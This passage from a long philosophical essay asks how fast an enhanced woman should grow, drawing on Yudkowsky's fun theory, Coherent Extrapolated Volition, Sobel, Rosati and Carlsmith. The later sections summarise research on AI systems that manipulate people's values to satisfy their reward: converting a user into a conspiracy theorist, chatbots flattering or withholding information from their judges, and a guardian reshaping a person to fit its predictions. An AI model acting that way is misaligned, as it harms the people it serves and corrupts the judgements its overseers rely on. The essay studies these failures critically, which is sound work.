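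Attachments to particular people would be less secure. If the woman could predict nearly everything her sister would say, then by the standard of novelty her sister would be like a cube she had already solved. Yudkowsky exempts very general things that are tied up with someone's identity or values. The woman could try to stretch that exemption to cover her sister, but if she were greatly enhanced, she might not want to.

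### How much growth a year

In January 2009 Yudkowsky calculated how long a life could keep improving. People notice proportional differences rather than absolute ones, so they may want their lives to improve by a fixed percentage each year rather than a fixed amount. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that quality of life grows with the cube of brain size and that people demand a 2 per cent improvement each year.

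If mental capacity is proportional to brain size, the same assumptions give a minimum speed of growth for the woman. The table also includes two relations in which capacity rises more slowly with brain size, and a demand for growth of 10 per cent a year.

| Quality of life grows with | Time to double capacity, for 2% a year | Time to double capacity, for 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 35 years | 7 years |
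| The square of brain size | 70 years | 15 years |
| The cube of brain size | 105 years | 22 years |

The slow schedule, at one doubling every thirty years, is fast enough for someone who wants life to improve by 2 per cent a year but too slow for someone who wants 10. If Fun Space grows exponentially with brain size, as Yudkowsky guessed in 2002, a small fixed addition to the brain each year would be enough, and a person could grow far more slowly than any of these rates. The minimum therefore depends on how Fun Space grows with brain size, which nobody has measured, and on how much improvement the person wants. One of Yudkowsky's readers wanted none and thought he could be satisfied with a life that got better and worse at random, partly because his memory was poor enough to keep the good times fresh.

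The calculation also gives a reason not to hurry. Under Yudkowsky's cubic assumption, a hundredfold increase would allow about 700 years of 2 per cent annual improvements. On the fast schedule she would use up that increase in a week, and then need further growth or some other way to keep her life interesting.

The supply of matter also limits growth. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind improving at 2 per cent a year, starting from a single atom, would need every atom in the observable universe after about 28,000 years. Starting from a human brain, which has about 10²⁶ atoms, it would take about 19,000 years. If the woman kept doubling every thirty years, and each doubling took twice as much matter, she would reach the same limit in about 5,400 years. At one doubling a day, she would reach it in six months. Someone who added a fixed amount each year could go on for far longer, perhaps until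 the end of the universe.

This is the clearest argument for slow growth in the fun theory essays, because it treats growth as something a person can run out of. But it assumes that improvement itself makes life good. If a good life depends more on the level a person has reached, she is better off reaching it early and staying there.

### What a leap would miss

*Complex Novelty* also argues against growing too fast. Yudkowsky expects enhanced people to feel some sadness at having to become smarter and leave their old challenges behind after exploring only a tiny part of what their level of intelligence offered. He compares this to his habit in computer games of trying to kill every monster before moving on.

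On the fast schedule, the woman would spend one day at twice her present capacity. She might have time for a few hard puzzles and a conversation with her sister. By the end of the week, the problems that could have absorbed her for decades would be trivial. She would know the answers without the pleasure of finding them, and those problems could never be hard for her again. She might also lack some understanding, because certain insights depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky says, for example, that inventing group theory is easier if you have already solved a Rubik's Cube.

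How much this loss matters depends on how quickly Fun Space grows. Suppose again that it grows with the cube of capacity. Each doubling of capacity then makes it eight times larger, and all the lower levels combined contain only about a seventh as much as the top one. A woman who leapt to the top would miss about an eighth of the total. The greater the rewards of growth, the less she loses by skipping levels, so the argument that minds must grow partly undermines the argument against growing too fast.

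Someone who prefers the slow schedule could answer that Fun Space isn't a single quantity. Struggling with a proof at twice her present capacity may give the woman something she couldn't get at a hundred times, just as no adult pleasure quite replaces being six at the seaside. That seems plausible, but each level she would pass through on the slow schedule would also offer things she couldn't get at other levels, and thirty years there would leave nearly all of them unexplored. She would get more out of thirty years at a level than out of one day, but the argument doesn't show that thirty years is better than ten or a thousand.

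### Help that leaves nothing to do

Yudkowsky's other worry about speed concerns the guardian. In *Free to Optimize* he imagines an AI that makes sure you end up with at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. Your work makes no difference to whether you reach $1 million, even though you earn 99.975 per cent of it, because if you had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole amount.

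Now suppose the AI gives everyone $1 million whatever they do, and you earn $999,750 on top of it. This AI has given you four thousand times as much money and interfered less, because every dollar you earned made you a dollar richer. Yudkowsky concludes that people can reasonably care about how a powerful helper reaches its decisions, as well as what they receive. He adds that when people believe help is completely reliable, it can sap their motivation even if it doesn't determine the result, as a $100 million trust fund does to some children.

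His suggested remedy is a guardian that improves the rules of the world and then mostly stops intervening. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, as engineers use gravity. He would rather change people's surroundings than change people. Where people must change, he would change them slowly, at what he calls a eudaimonic rate, one that suits a flourishing life, though he doesn't say what that rate is.

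*Amputation of Destiny* applies this to the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years under the care of superintelligent Minds, and then most choose to die. They never get cleverer, and when they want something they ask a Mind. Yudkowsky suspects these facts are connected. He thinks the citizens lack what he calls living by your own strength, and that the Minds have replaced them as the main characters. He would have people grow into Minds themselves over time, and would keep superintelligences from competing with them in the meantime.

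These essays support slow growth less than they seem to. If the guardian redesigns the woman's brain, she hasn't done it by her own effort, whether it takes a week or two centuries, because waiting for an upgrade is not work. She would be living more by her own strength if she had to understand each change before she received it, or helped to design it. Yudkowsky made a similar point when a reader asked about races between people who redesign themselves. He answered that thinking with a mind you have rewritten yourself makes for a purer contest than thinking with circuits you don't understand. Learning enough to take part would slow the woman's growth, but only as a side effect.

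These essays even give one reason to grow quickly. The citizens of the Culture are overshadowed because their minds stay small, and the woman will depend on a far greater mind until her own has grown a good deal. Spending two centuries on the slow schedule would prolong that dependence.

The arguments for growing and against leaping leave open a very wide range of speeds. One doubling a day looks too fast for anyone who lives at the ordinary pace and wants to explore each level, and never doubling looks too slow for someone who wants her life to keep improving over thousands of years. One doubling a day is about 38,000 times as fast as one every 105 years, and any reason fun theory gives for preferring one part of that range rests on somebody's tastes.

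### Whether boredom could be edited away

A person who can redesign her mind needn't grow to avoid boredom, because she could remove the boredom instead, as Peer's software does for him. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* replies that people want novelty for its own sake. Evolution probably gave us boredom because exploring was useful, but we now value variety even when it isn't useful, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would explore until it had a good method and then repeat it forever. It would lose nothing by its own standards, but most people don't want to live like that.

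This answer explains why the woman might refuse the edit now, even though she would see no mistake afterwards, like the victims in Agar's body snatchers example. But it gives her a reason to refuse only if she already prefers variety.

Yudkowsky also accepts some edits of the same kind. In 2002 he proposed that a mind able to watch its own lowest-level workings should switch off boredom about them, because it would otherwise find its own thinking tedious. In 2009 he hesitated to remove people's tendency to get used to good fortune, because that came close to tampering with boredom. But twin studies suggest that each person drifts back to a partly inherited level of happiness, and he would delete that tendency "without a qualm" if nothing in people's surroundings could shift the level. These judgements may all be reasonable, but they are about which parts of human nature are worth keeping,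 and nobody can derive them from the size of Fun Space.

A simpler objection is that if what matters is feeling good, the guardian could stimulate the woman's brain directly and leave her intelligence as it is. Yudkowsky answers that he wouldn't want to be a passive blob, however happy, and that people care about things outside their own heads. Someone in love wants the other person to be real and not a convincing puppet, even if she could never tell the difference. Many people share this view, but some of his readers didn't. One saw no reason to refuse pure pleasure once there was no more suffering to prevent, and another was more horrified by the thought of proving useless theorems forever.

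The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Hanson said that many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a promotion, it is for the status and not for anything it might teach them. Another reader divided people into those who can play the same racing game thousands of times and those who need a new adventure. A third replied that even people with settled lives meet more novelty than they realise, and would find real repetition unbearable.

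Hanson's objection is serious for anyone who wants to turn fun theory into a rule. Yudkowsky loves puzzles, science fiction and getting better at things, and his essays' examples of a good life are full of all three. A gardener who enjoys the same fifty tasks every year may have found something that fun theory undervalues. Even among people who want to grow, the right pace will differ. The first reader to comment on *Amputation of Destiny* predicted that out of six billion people, at least one would sincerely want to grow as fast as possible. That person could soon make everyone else's efforts superfluous, which Yudkowsky was trying to prevent by keeping the Minds away. But the reader also thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because other people weren't ready for it.

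### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom took up many of these questions in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. He assumes that technology has developed about as far as it can and that society is peaceful and well governed. Machines then do all the jobs. He thinks this creates a deeper problem than unemployment, because people would also lose the practical reasons for much of what they do in their spare time. They would not need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. They could also change their own minds more or less at will.

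Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. The feeling is a state of the brain, and people with that much control over their brains could get rid of it. Their lives might still be boring, in the sense of lacking anything that deserves interest, and a cheerful person could lead such a life without knowing it. This is more or less Yudkowsky's complaint about Peer. Bostrom gives it less weight because interest is only one of several things that can make a life good. He puts pleasure first among the defences of utopia, and adds rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, purposes they create, and ties to other people and traditions. Someone who had plenty of these might not miss novelty very much.

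Created purposes bear most directly on how fast the woman should grow. She can adopt a goal that rules out shortcuts, such as climbing to a summit on foot rather than taking a helicopter. She could even use technology to give herself a strong desire for that goal. Other people can also give her purposes, for instance by wanting her to do something for them through her own effort. The weakness of such purposes is that she can usually drop them when they become hard, unlike hunger or a sick child.

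The woman could treat enhancement the same way. She might decide to take each doubling only after mastering what the last one made possible, and ask the guardian to refuse if she later begged for a shortcut. The refusal would give her project some of the firmness that invented purposes lack. It would also slow her to a pace that suited her and that she had chosen. Her neighbour, who may find the exercise pointless, could still go faster.

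## Asking what people would want if they had already grown

The woman's neighbour may be right that working through each level is pointless, and after two centuries she might agree with him. A guardian that could foresee this might save her the trouble by giving her now the pace she would choose once she had grown. Yudkowsky (2004) set out the best-known version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that people give the first superintelligent AI the goal of working out what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions. He called the paper provisional and said he might scrap the idea within a year. Most of its terms also fit a decision by one person.

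### The diamond in the other box

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes and let him look, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him be disappointed so that he chooses more carefully next time. A guardian that knew the woman would regret a one-week enhancement would have similar choices, and refusing her request is only one of them.

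Fred needs to learn only one fact to choose box B. Yudkowsky also imagines a hunter-gatherer Fred who has to say what the code of a superintelligent AI should look like. This Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he has never thought of, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible future Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. The woman's question about speed could resemble either case. She may need only a fact about side effects, or she may have to change a great deal before she can answer.

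### Knowing more, thinking faster and growing up

Yudkowsky describes the better conditions in a few phrases that he admits are poetic. "Knew more" covers cases like the diamond. The woman might want to finish in a week because she thinks side effects appear at once. If they actually took two years to appear and she knew that, she would probably choose a slower pace.

"Thought faster" covers conclusions a person would reach with more or better thinking. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking with more neurons, so it covers much of what enhancement would do.

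People also have desires they would rather not have. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He believes he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, if the woman wanted to finish in a week mainly to outdo a colleague, and was ashamed of her envy, a guardian could give that wish less weight.

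The phrase "grown up farther together" adds time and other people to the prediction. People ordinarily develop by arguing with others and learning from them, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to include that in predicting what someone would become, rather than imagine her making all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

Fast enhancement would meet only some of these conditions. After a week, the woman would know more and think faster, but she would have had only a week of growing up with anyone. Yudkowsky explains what the AI is trying to approximate by imagining giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion is after fifty years of growing up. The AI might calculate the answer in a second, but the person it consults would have had decades to mature. A guardian that followed this description would therefore be asking a version of the woman who had grown slowly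 whether slow growth is better.

### Spread, muddle and distance

*Spread*, one of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, is how unpredictable or random the result is. For example, there might be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate. If the guardian predicts that the woman would be glad of the fast schedule in half her possible futures and sorry in the other half, it has no reason to choose that schedule for her. Yudkowsky advises leaving options open in such cases until people decide. This favours starting slowly, because she can still speed up after doubling once, whereas finishing quickly would rule out taking her time.

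*Muddle* is self-contradiction in a person's wishes, as when she wouldn't want a banana once she had one but would complain if she didn't get it. The woman's wishes about speed would be muddled if she would regret the one-week schedule and equally resent the two-century one. The guardian then couldn't choose a speed by asking what she would want. It might do better to look for a cause behind both complaints. For instance, she might dislike being out of step with her sister, whom she would outpace on the one-week schedule and might outlive on the two-century one.

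*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how shaky the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky grades it as follows, with examples about the woman added for this report.

| Distance | What she would make of the wish now | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is her actual decision | Finish in a week |
| Short | She would readily agree once someone explained it | Wait two years after the first doubling, because side effects can take that long |
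| Medium | It would seem obvious only after long education and argument | Spend decades at each level for what that level alone offers |
| Long | She would find it incomprehensible, rather than outrageous or annoying | Change pace for a reason no present human can follow |

Yudkowsky thinks people who help each other should keep to short distances, because their predictions are unreliable and they are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, with exceptions such as parents and children. Yudkowsky would let a superintelligent AI go further because it could predict better. But if the guardian overruled the woman for a medium-distance reason, she couldn't easily tell its conduct from that of a politician who claims to know what she really wants.

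Yudkowsky says the AI must start from a person's present idea of wisdom and work out what her idea of wisdom would be if she knew more and thought faster. It must then repeat this from the new idea, keeping track of the growing distance. This is a form of step comparison, so her imagined successors could go wrong as Gandhi does with his pills. The advantage is that the guardian would see where the series led before she took the first step.

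### Why a warning should count for more than advice

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake. More generally, he thinks distance and spread should weaken the case for making something happen much faster than the case for preventing something. Ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves people free to choose among the rest, while steering them into one closes off nearly everything else.

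Agar's body snatchers suggest another reason, since people tend to approve of what they have become whether or not the change was good. Suppose 95 per cent of people would be glad after a good change and 90 per cent after a bad one, and the guardian initially gives a particular change a 50 per cent chance of being good. A prediction that the woman will be glad raises that chance only to 51 per cent, while a prediction that she will be sorry lowers it to 33 per cent.

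On this approach, if the woman's distant self warned against finishing in a week, the guardian should take the warning seriously even if it couldn't explain her reason. If she recommended exactly one doubling every eleven years, the guardian should require far stronger evidence before following her advice. The distinction is less clear when warnings conflict. She might also warn against taking two centuries, and a guardian that obeyed enough warnings could rule out every speed, as well as not enhancing her at all.

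Yudkowsky could accept letting a wish he can't understand make decisions, but only if there were a reason he could understand. Otherwise, he says, it is hard to remember why he cares. The woman could have such a reason if, for example, her enhanced self's earlier warnings had nearly always come true. She would then be trusting a record she could check, as a patient trusts a doctor whose explanations she can't follow.

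While writing the paper, Yudkowsky came to think that fixed rules for weighing agreement and disagreement might make it too hard for people to adopt better ones. He therefore stopped treating some of these rules as a necessary part of the AI's starting design and presented them as suggestions about what would make a good place to live.

### Infants, and the advice to go slowly

Yudkowsky also considers whether an AI should extrapolate each person separately instead of combining everyone's wishes. One of his worries is about infants. A six-month-old's genes and parents set her on course to become an adult. She doesn't want to become one, and nothing else in her mind directs her to. If an AI gave her more knowledge and faster thought and consulted only her own wishes, it might turn her into what Yudkowsky calls a "super-infant", an immensely capable mind that never developed into that of an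 adult human.

Unlike an infant, the woman at thirty has ideas about what sort of person to become. But she too would depend partly on things outside her own head to develop further, such as friends who disagree with her and events she didn't choose. An enhancement that multiplied her present abilities within a week might therefore make her more powerful without making her much more mature.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know that super-infants would be bad. A later civilisation might see them as one unusual kind of mind among many and ask what right anyone had to interfere. He suggests that people might instead require immature minds to reach a certain stage before choosing their own direction, just as a six-year-old might have to grow to eighteen first. Such a rule would still let the woman choose her speed if thirty counted as mature enough, but enhanced people might think thirty was too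 young.

His own advice to humanity was "Take it sloooow." He had just explained that he once wanted to forbid all effects on people without their consent, but had come to think this would remove a good deal of human nature. He had become more careful about what he was willing to give up. He also hoped that the AI would give humanity a breathing space to grow up. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, and their direct votes could gradually replace the AI's predictions. In the woman's case, the guardian would rely less on its forecasts as she developed.

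But Yudkowsky didn't want people's present values to have a simple veto over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Some abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might even have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He expects something about a good future to horrify people today because it will be better. If the guardian showed the woman a picture of herself at 230 and she was horrified, she might be reacting to a real loss or only to unfamiliar customs.

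Yudkowsky considered letting a person, whom he called a Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI takes irreversible action. The judge would need unusual tolerance to avoid rejecting a good future. He thought that letting anyone look was as serious a step as proceeding without anyone looking.

### When both later selves are pleased

Suppose the woman asks at thirty to finish her enhancement in a week. For each schedule, the guardian predicts what she would say at 230 if asked what her thirty-year-old self should do. By then, she would have spent two centuries at the hundredfold level on the fast schedule, but would have only just reached it on the gradual one.

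Neither woman would change places with the other. The first recommends enhancement within a week. She has spent two centuries on thoughts the second is only beginning to have, and she can't see why anyone would delay them. The second recommends going slowly. She explored each level before leaving it, and she thinks the first woman's account of her own early life sounds like a summary of somebody else's.

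This resembles spread, since there are two possible answers, but the guardian's choice would determine which came true. It isn't muddle, because the woman would be content whichever schedule she followed. A guardian that promised to do whatever she would later approve of could keep its promise with either schedule, so the promise wouldn't help it choose.

The guardian could compare more than the predicted women's approval by asking each whether she still has the attachments that the thirty-year-old most wants to keep. It could also consult less distant selves. Like a volunteer who goes first, a self one doubling ahead would know that level much better on the slow schedule than on the fast one, but the slow schedule would also have given her values thirty years to change.

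It may be harder to predict what one person would want than what a large population would. Yudkowsky accepts that having to avoid creating conscious simulations could limit how accurately the AI predicts individuals. But it might still be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with something. The guardian could therefore know that about four in five people would be glad to have gone slowly, without knowing whether this woman would be one of them.

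### Whether a fully informed self can advise the present one

Philosophers had already raised doubts about the similar theory that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. They call this imagined person an ideal adviser. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) argued that an adviser must know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them, and that it may be impossible for one person to know this about both.

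Some lives depend on not knowing certain things. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't experience a closed religious community the way a member who has never known anything else does. Likewise, once the woman has thought with a hundred times her present capacity, she can't find an ordinary evening with her sister as absorbing as an unenhanced person would. The guardian could wipe her memory between the two lives and restore it afterwards. But she would then have to compare them from some point of view, and either life might have changed that point of view.

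Sobel also suggested that the ideal adviser might think ordinary life hardly worth living. She might see becoming her unenhanced self much as we would see suffering severe brain damage. If she thought the ordinary woman would be better off dead, few people would consider that good advice.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati asked why the adviser's opinion should matter to the person receiving it. What moves a person depends on her character as well as her information. An adviser able to appreciate every life the person might lead would need a very different character from hers, and the person could reasonably ask why that adviser's reactions should decide what is good for her. Enhancement makes this problem worse, because the changes that make the adviser better informed also make her more of a stranger to the person she advises.

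The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that learning changes people's goals as well as showing them how to achieve the ones they have. A hunter who wanted to become chief might, after enough education, care only about abstract mathematics. A commenter answers that the AI would ask the extrapolated person, as an adviser, what the earlier one should want. The adviser doesn't have to recommend what she now wants for herself, just as someone who has seen a film may not care to see it again but can still recommend it to a friend.

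This works when the adviser has simply lost interest in something. The enhanced woman could recommend novels to her younger self even if they bored her now. It helps less if her idea of what makes a life good has changed. Someone who recommends a film to a friend usually shares some of the friend's taste. If he has come to think all films are a waste of time, his knowledge of them doesn't make him a good guide for a friend who loves them.

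A better reply uses an adviser who is only slightly idealised. Fred needs to know which box holds the diamond, but he doesn't need to experience every possible human life. The woman might consult a version of herself who has her present mind but knows how a thousand volunteers fared at each speed. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are weak against such an adviser. They are strongest against an adviser who has changed greatly from the person being advised, and Yudkowsky was already reluctant to follow positive advice from that kind of adviser.

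### Different ways of growing up give different answers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single extrapolated self to consult. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) contrasts people with an imaginary AI whose programmers have written its goal in one place. The programmers could make that AI far more intelligent and check that its goal stayed the same. People's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so they have no separate goal to hold fixed. Idealizing a person therefore partly creates the values it is supposed to discover.

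The order in which someone learns things may affect the values she ends up with, even if she eventually learns everything. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She might call this change brainwashing before reading the book, but afterward she would think it had opened her eyes. Stipulating that her ideal self has "full information" doesn't settle which description is right.

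Enhancing the woman within a week and enhancing her over two centuries are two such processes. The guardian wants to learn which speed is better by asking what she would want once she had grown, but it can't predict her answer without first deciding how she grows.

The AI could ask her at thirty which of the two later selves she would rather trust. Carlsmith sees a drawback in relying on people's present attitudes, which may conflict or be mistaken. Asking an idealised version of her to choose the process is circular, like using the best voting system to count a vote on which voting system is best. A process that gives a person certain values will often also lead them to approve of that process.

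Stricter checking doesn't solve this, because at some point somebody has to stop and accept a result that a longer process might have changed. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten reviewing every step. He could always ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who was checking the reviewers.

People who favour extrapolation can hope that different reasonable processes will lead to similar values. Yudkowsky thinks that many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, so better conditions should reduce them. He also thinks love adds up across people in a way that mutual hatreds don't. But he insisted that if humanity's wishes did not agree, the AI should report failure rather than force an answer.

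Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered that failure likely. A prediction gives a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and one set of wishes may not fit them all. He preferred an AI that kept interacting with people to one that calculated their final volition in advance. "Final" overstates the difference, because Yudkowsky meant his calculation as a starting point that people could later replace. With continuing interaction, the guardian would ask the woman again after every doubling. It would have real answers instead of predicted ones, but each would come from someone whom the previous doubling had changed.

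Later research gives only modest support to the hope of agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. One contributor, the philosopher William MacAskill, had previously put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after encountering some of the essay's arguments, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further. These estimates don't depend only on whether people's values converge, but they don't suggest he expects reflection to lead nearly everyone to the same good conclusion.

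Partial agreement may be enough for some decisions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure it would be a mistake. The woman's fast and slow selves might likewise agree that she shouldn't take all 6.64 doublings in one night with an untested implant. That would rule out some reckless schedules but still leave her many others to choose from.

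Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their possible future selves as advisers without authority over them. He especially trusts an imagined version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions would do, but is no more intelligent than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it, and he trusts it less as he imagines it growing stranger. He thinks a person must choose what to become, because she can't settle that choice by prediction. The woman could accept this and still want the guardian's forecasts as information about where each speed of enhancement leads. But the guardian couldn't then defend overruling her by saying that she had really wanted to be overruled.

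### When the guardian can influence the answer

The guardian can change what the woman wants as well as predict it, which gives it an easy way to satisfy her. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) warn that the easiest way for an AI to satisfy human desires might be to rewire people so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. They recommend theories based on ideal preferences as more promising. But an AI that relied on a person's later approval could cheat in a similar way, by shaping the person who gives it.

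Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. In their model, an AI acts over *H* steps, and each action can affect both the world and the person's state of mind. Let θₜ be her state of mind at step *t*, and let *R*(θ, *t*) be how highly someone in state of mind θ rates what happens at that step. The AI could try to maximise any of these totals, each added up over all the steps:

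- by the initial self's values, the sum of *R*(θ₀, *t*)
- by the current self's values at each step, the sum of *R*(θₜ, *t*)
- by the final self's values, the sum of *R*(θ_H, *t*)

If her values never changed, the three totals would be the same. If they change, the AI may have to choose whose judgement counts, and each choice can go wrong.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more at +100. An AI that scores each step by the values he holds at that step loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead by the third, so it converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this with systems that recommend videos or posts and learn from each click, since those systems can also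 gain by changing what their users like.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial values would prevent this if he started out hating conspiracy theories. If he started as a believer, the AI would keep him one, and would draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Following a person's initial values can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

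Scoring by the final self leaves the AI even freer to influence people, because the objections of earlier selves don't count. The AI would have reason to convert Bob even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive when developers train chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers, since a chatbot can win approval by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

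The choice also affects how fast enhancement should go. Suppose the woman asks at thirty for the two-century schedule, but at ninety, after two doublings, she wants to finish within a week.

| Whose values count | What the guardian does when she is ninety | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | Keeps her to the slow schedule | She may have learned something that the thirty-year-old didn't know |
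| Current self | Lets her finish, or changes her mind if that would satisfy her more | It gains by making her easy to please |
| Final self | Whatever the woman at the end will praise | It can shape her to praise anything |
| Extrapolated self | Whatever she would want under better conditions | Somebody has to choose the conditions |

Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's proposal in the last group, where the AI relies on one set of values that somebody has chosen as correct. They add that pursuing those values could still produce a person who doesn't share them, as with Derek. If the woman's extrapolated self wanted her to become a great mathematician, the guardian might turn her into a great mathematician who wished she had done something else.

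A very long life makes the current-self problem worse, because a guardian that expects to look after someone for centuries plans very far ahead. Suppose that changing the woman against her wishes causes a one-time loss of 100 units of satisfaction and a gain of 0.01 units each day afterwards. The gains make up for the loss after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the changed person can be better satisfied on average by some fixed amount, influencing her becomes the best policy once the AI plans far enough ahead.

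Making the AI look only a short way ahead isn't a reliable solution. It would have less time to carry out elaborate manipulation, but it would also ignore harm that appears later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of misleading headlines, which attract clicks at first but eventually lose readers' trust. A guardian that considered only the next week might approve an enhancement whose side effects took two years to appear.

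They also propose a cautious rule under which the AI may influence someone only if every set of values that person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects all the woman's possible selves from a guardian that favours one of them. But often the only policy the rule permits is doing nothing, as in Bob's case. If even one possible version of the woman would hate being enhanced, the guardian couldn't enhance her at any speed.

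The model includes only states of mind that the woman could actually reach, so it may leave out her extrapolated self. It also can't directly represent her wishes about how her values change. She might be happy to come to love music by listening to it but object to an implant that would leave her with the same values. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people judge the changes themselves would give a clearer account of which influences are legitimate.

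They compare eight ways of scoring, including Yudkowsky's and the cautious rule, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain guardedly optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing selves. This is less reassuring about a guardian AI, which could wrongly predict what the woman will come to want and then alter her so that the prediction comes true, as a friend could not.

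## Whether a guardian should limit the speed, and by what means

If a guardian can't set the pace of the woman's enhancement by predicting what she will approve of, it can either let her choose the pace or hold her to a rule. The obvious rule is a maximum rate. Other rules would also slow her down but protect against different dangers.

### Seven kinds of rule

| Rule | Danger it meets | Danger it misses | Main cost |
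|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate | She finishes before anyone has seen the effects | Slow drift | Decades below the level she wants |
| Waiting period after each step | Side effects that appear late, and impulsive choices | Losses she doesn't mind | A delay at every step |
| Test of understanding before each step | Mistakes about what the step does | Experiences nobody can describe to her | Study, and exclusion for people who fail |
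| Trial with guaranteed return | Changes she dislikes | Changes that make her want to stay | Possibly forcing her back |
| Stored earlier self | Slow drift | Faults in the values she started with | A second person with claims of her own |
| Volunteers first | Harms common to most people | Harms peculiar to her | Risk for the volunteers and delay for everyone else |
| Advice without compulsion | Mistakes she would correct if told | Rashness, and pressure from rivals | Some avoidable losses |

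A maximum rate is the simplest limit to state, though it must also cap the size of each step. Its main fault is that a single rate slow enough for the person whose brain adapts worst would hold back many others who could safely go faster. A government might accept this fault because it can't examine every citizen's brain, but a guardian could probably examine them all.

A waiting period allows a quick step and then requires a pause. One precedent is Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which normally pays for a sterilisation only if the patient consented at least thirty days earlier. Officials introduced the rule in the 1970s, after doctors sterilised poor women without proper consent. Critics object that it keeps some poor women from an operation they want, while women with private insurance needn't wait. A guardian that made everyone wait would remove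 that unfairness, but it would still delay people who had nothing to reconsider.

A test of understanding would require the woman to explain, before each doubling, what it will probably do to her and what other people have lost by it. She could not learn from any explanation what a wholly new kind of experience is like, just as Mary could not learn from her textbooks what it is like to see red. The test would also get easier as the stakes rose, because each doubling would make the woman better at passing tests whether or not it made her wiser.

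A trial with guaranteed return protects her only if she wants to return, and the victims in Agar's body snatchers example wouldn't. The guardian could instead restore her after a year whatever she said, and let the restored woman decide whether to change permanently. But it might then have to restore her while she begged it not to. It would also have to decide how much of the year she should remember. She would know little more than before the trial if she remembered nothing, but some of her new values might come back with the memories if she kept them all.

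Sending volunteers first would reveal common dangers fairly quickly, but finding rare ones would take many volunteers. Suppose 300 volunteers reach a level and none of them lose the attachments they most wanted to keep. If the true risk were 1 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the guardian could be reasonably confident only that the risk is below 1 in 100. People who offer to go first may also be unusually willing to change, which would make them a poor guide to how the woman would feel.

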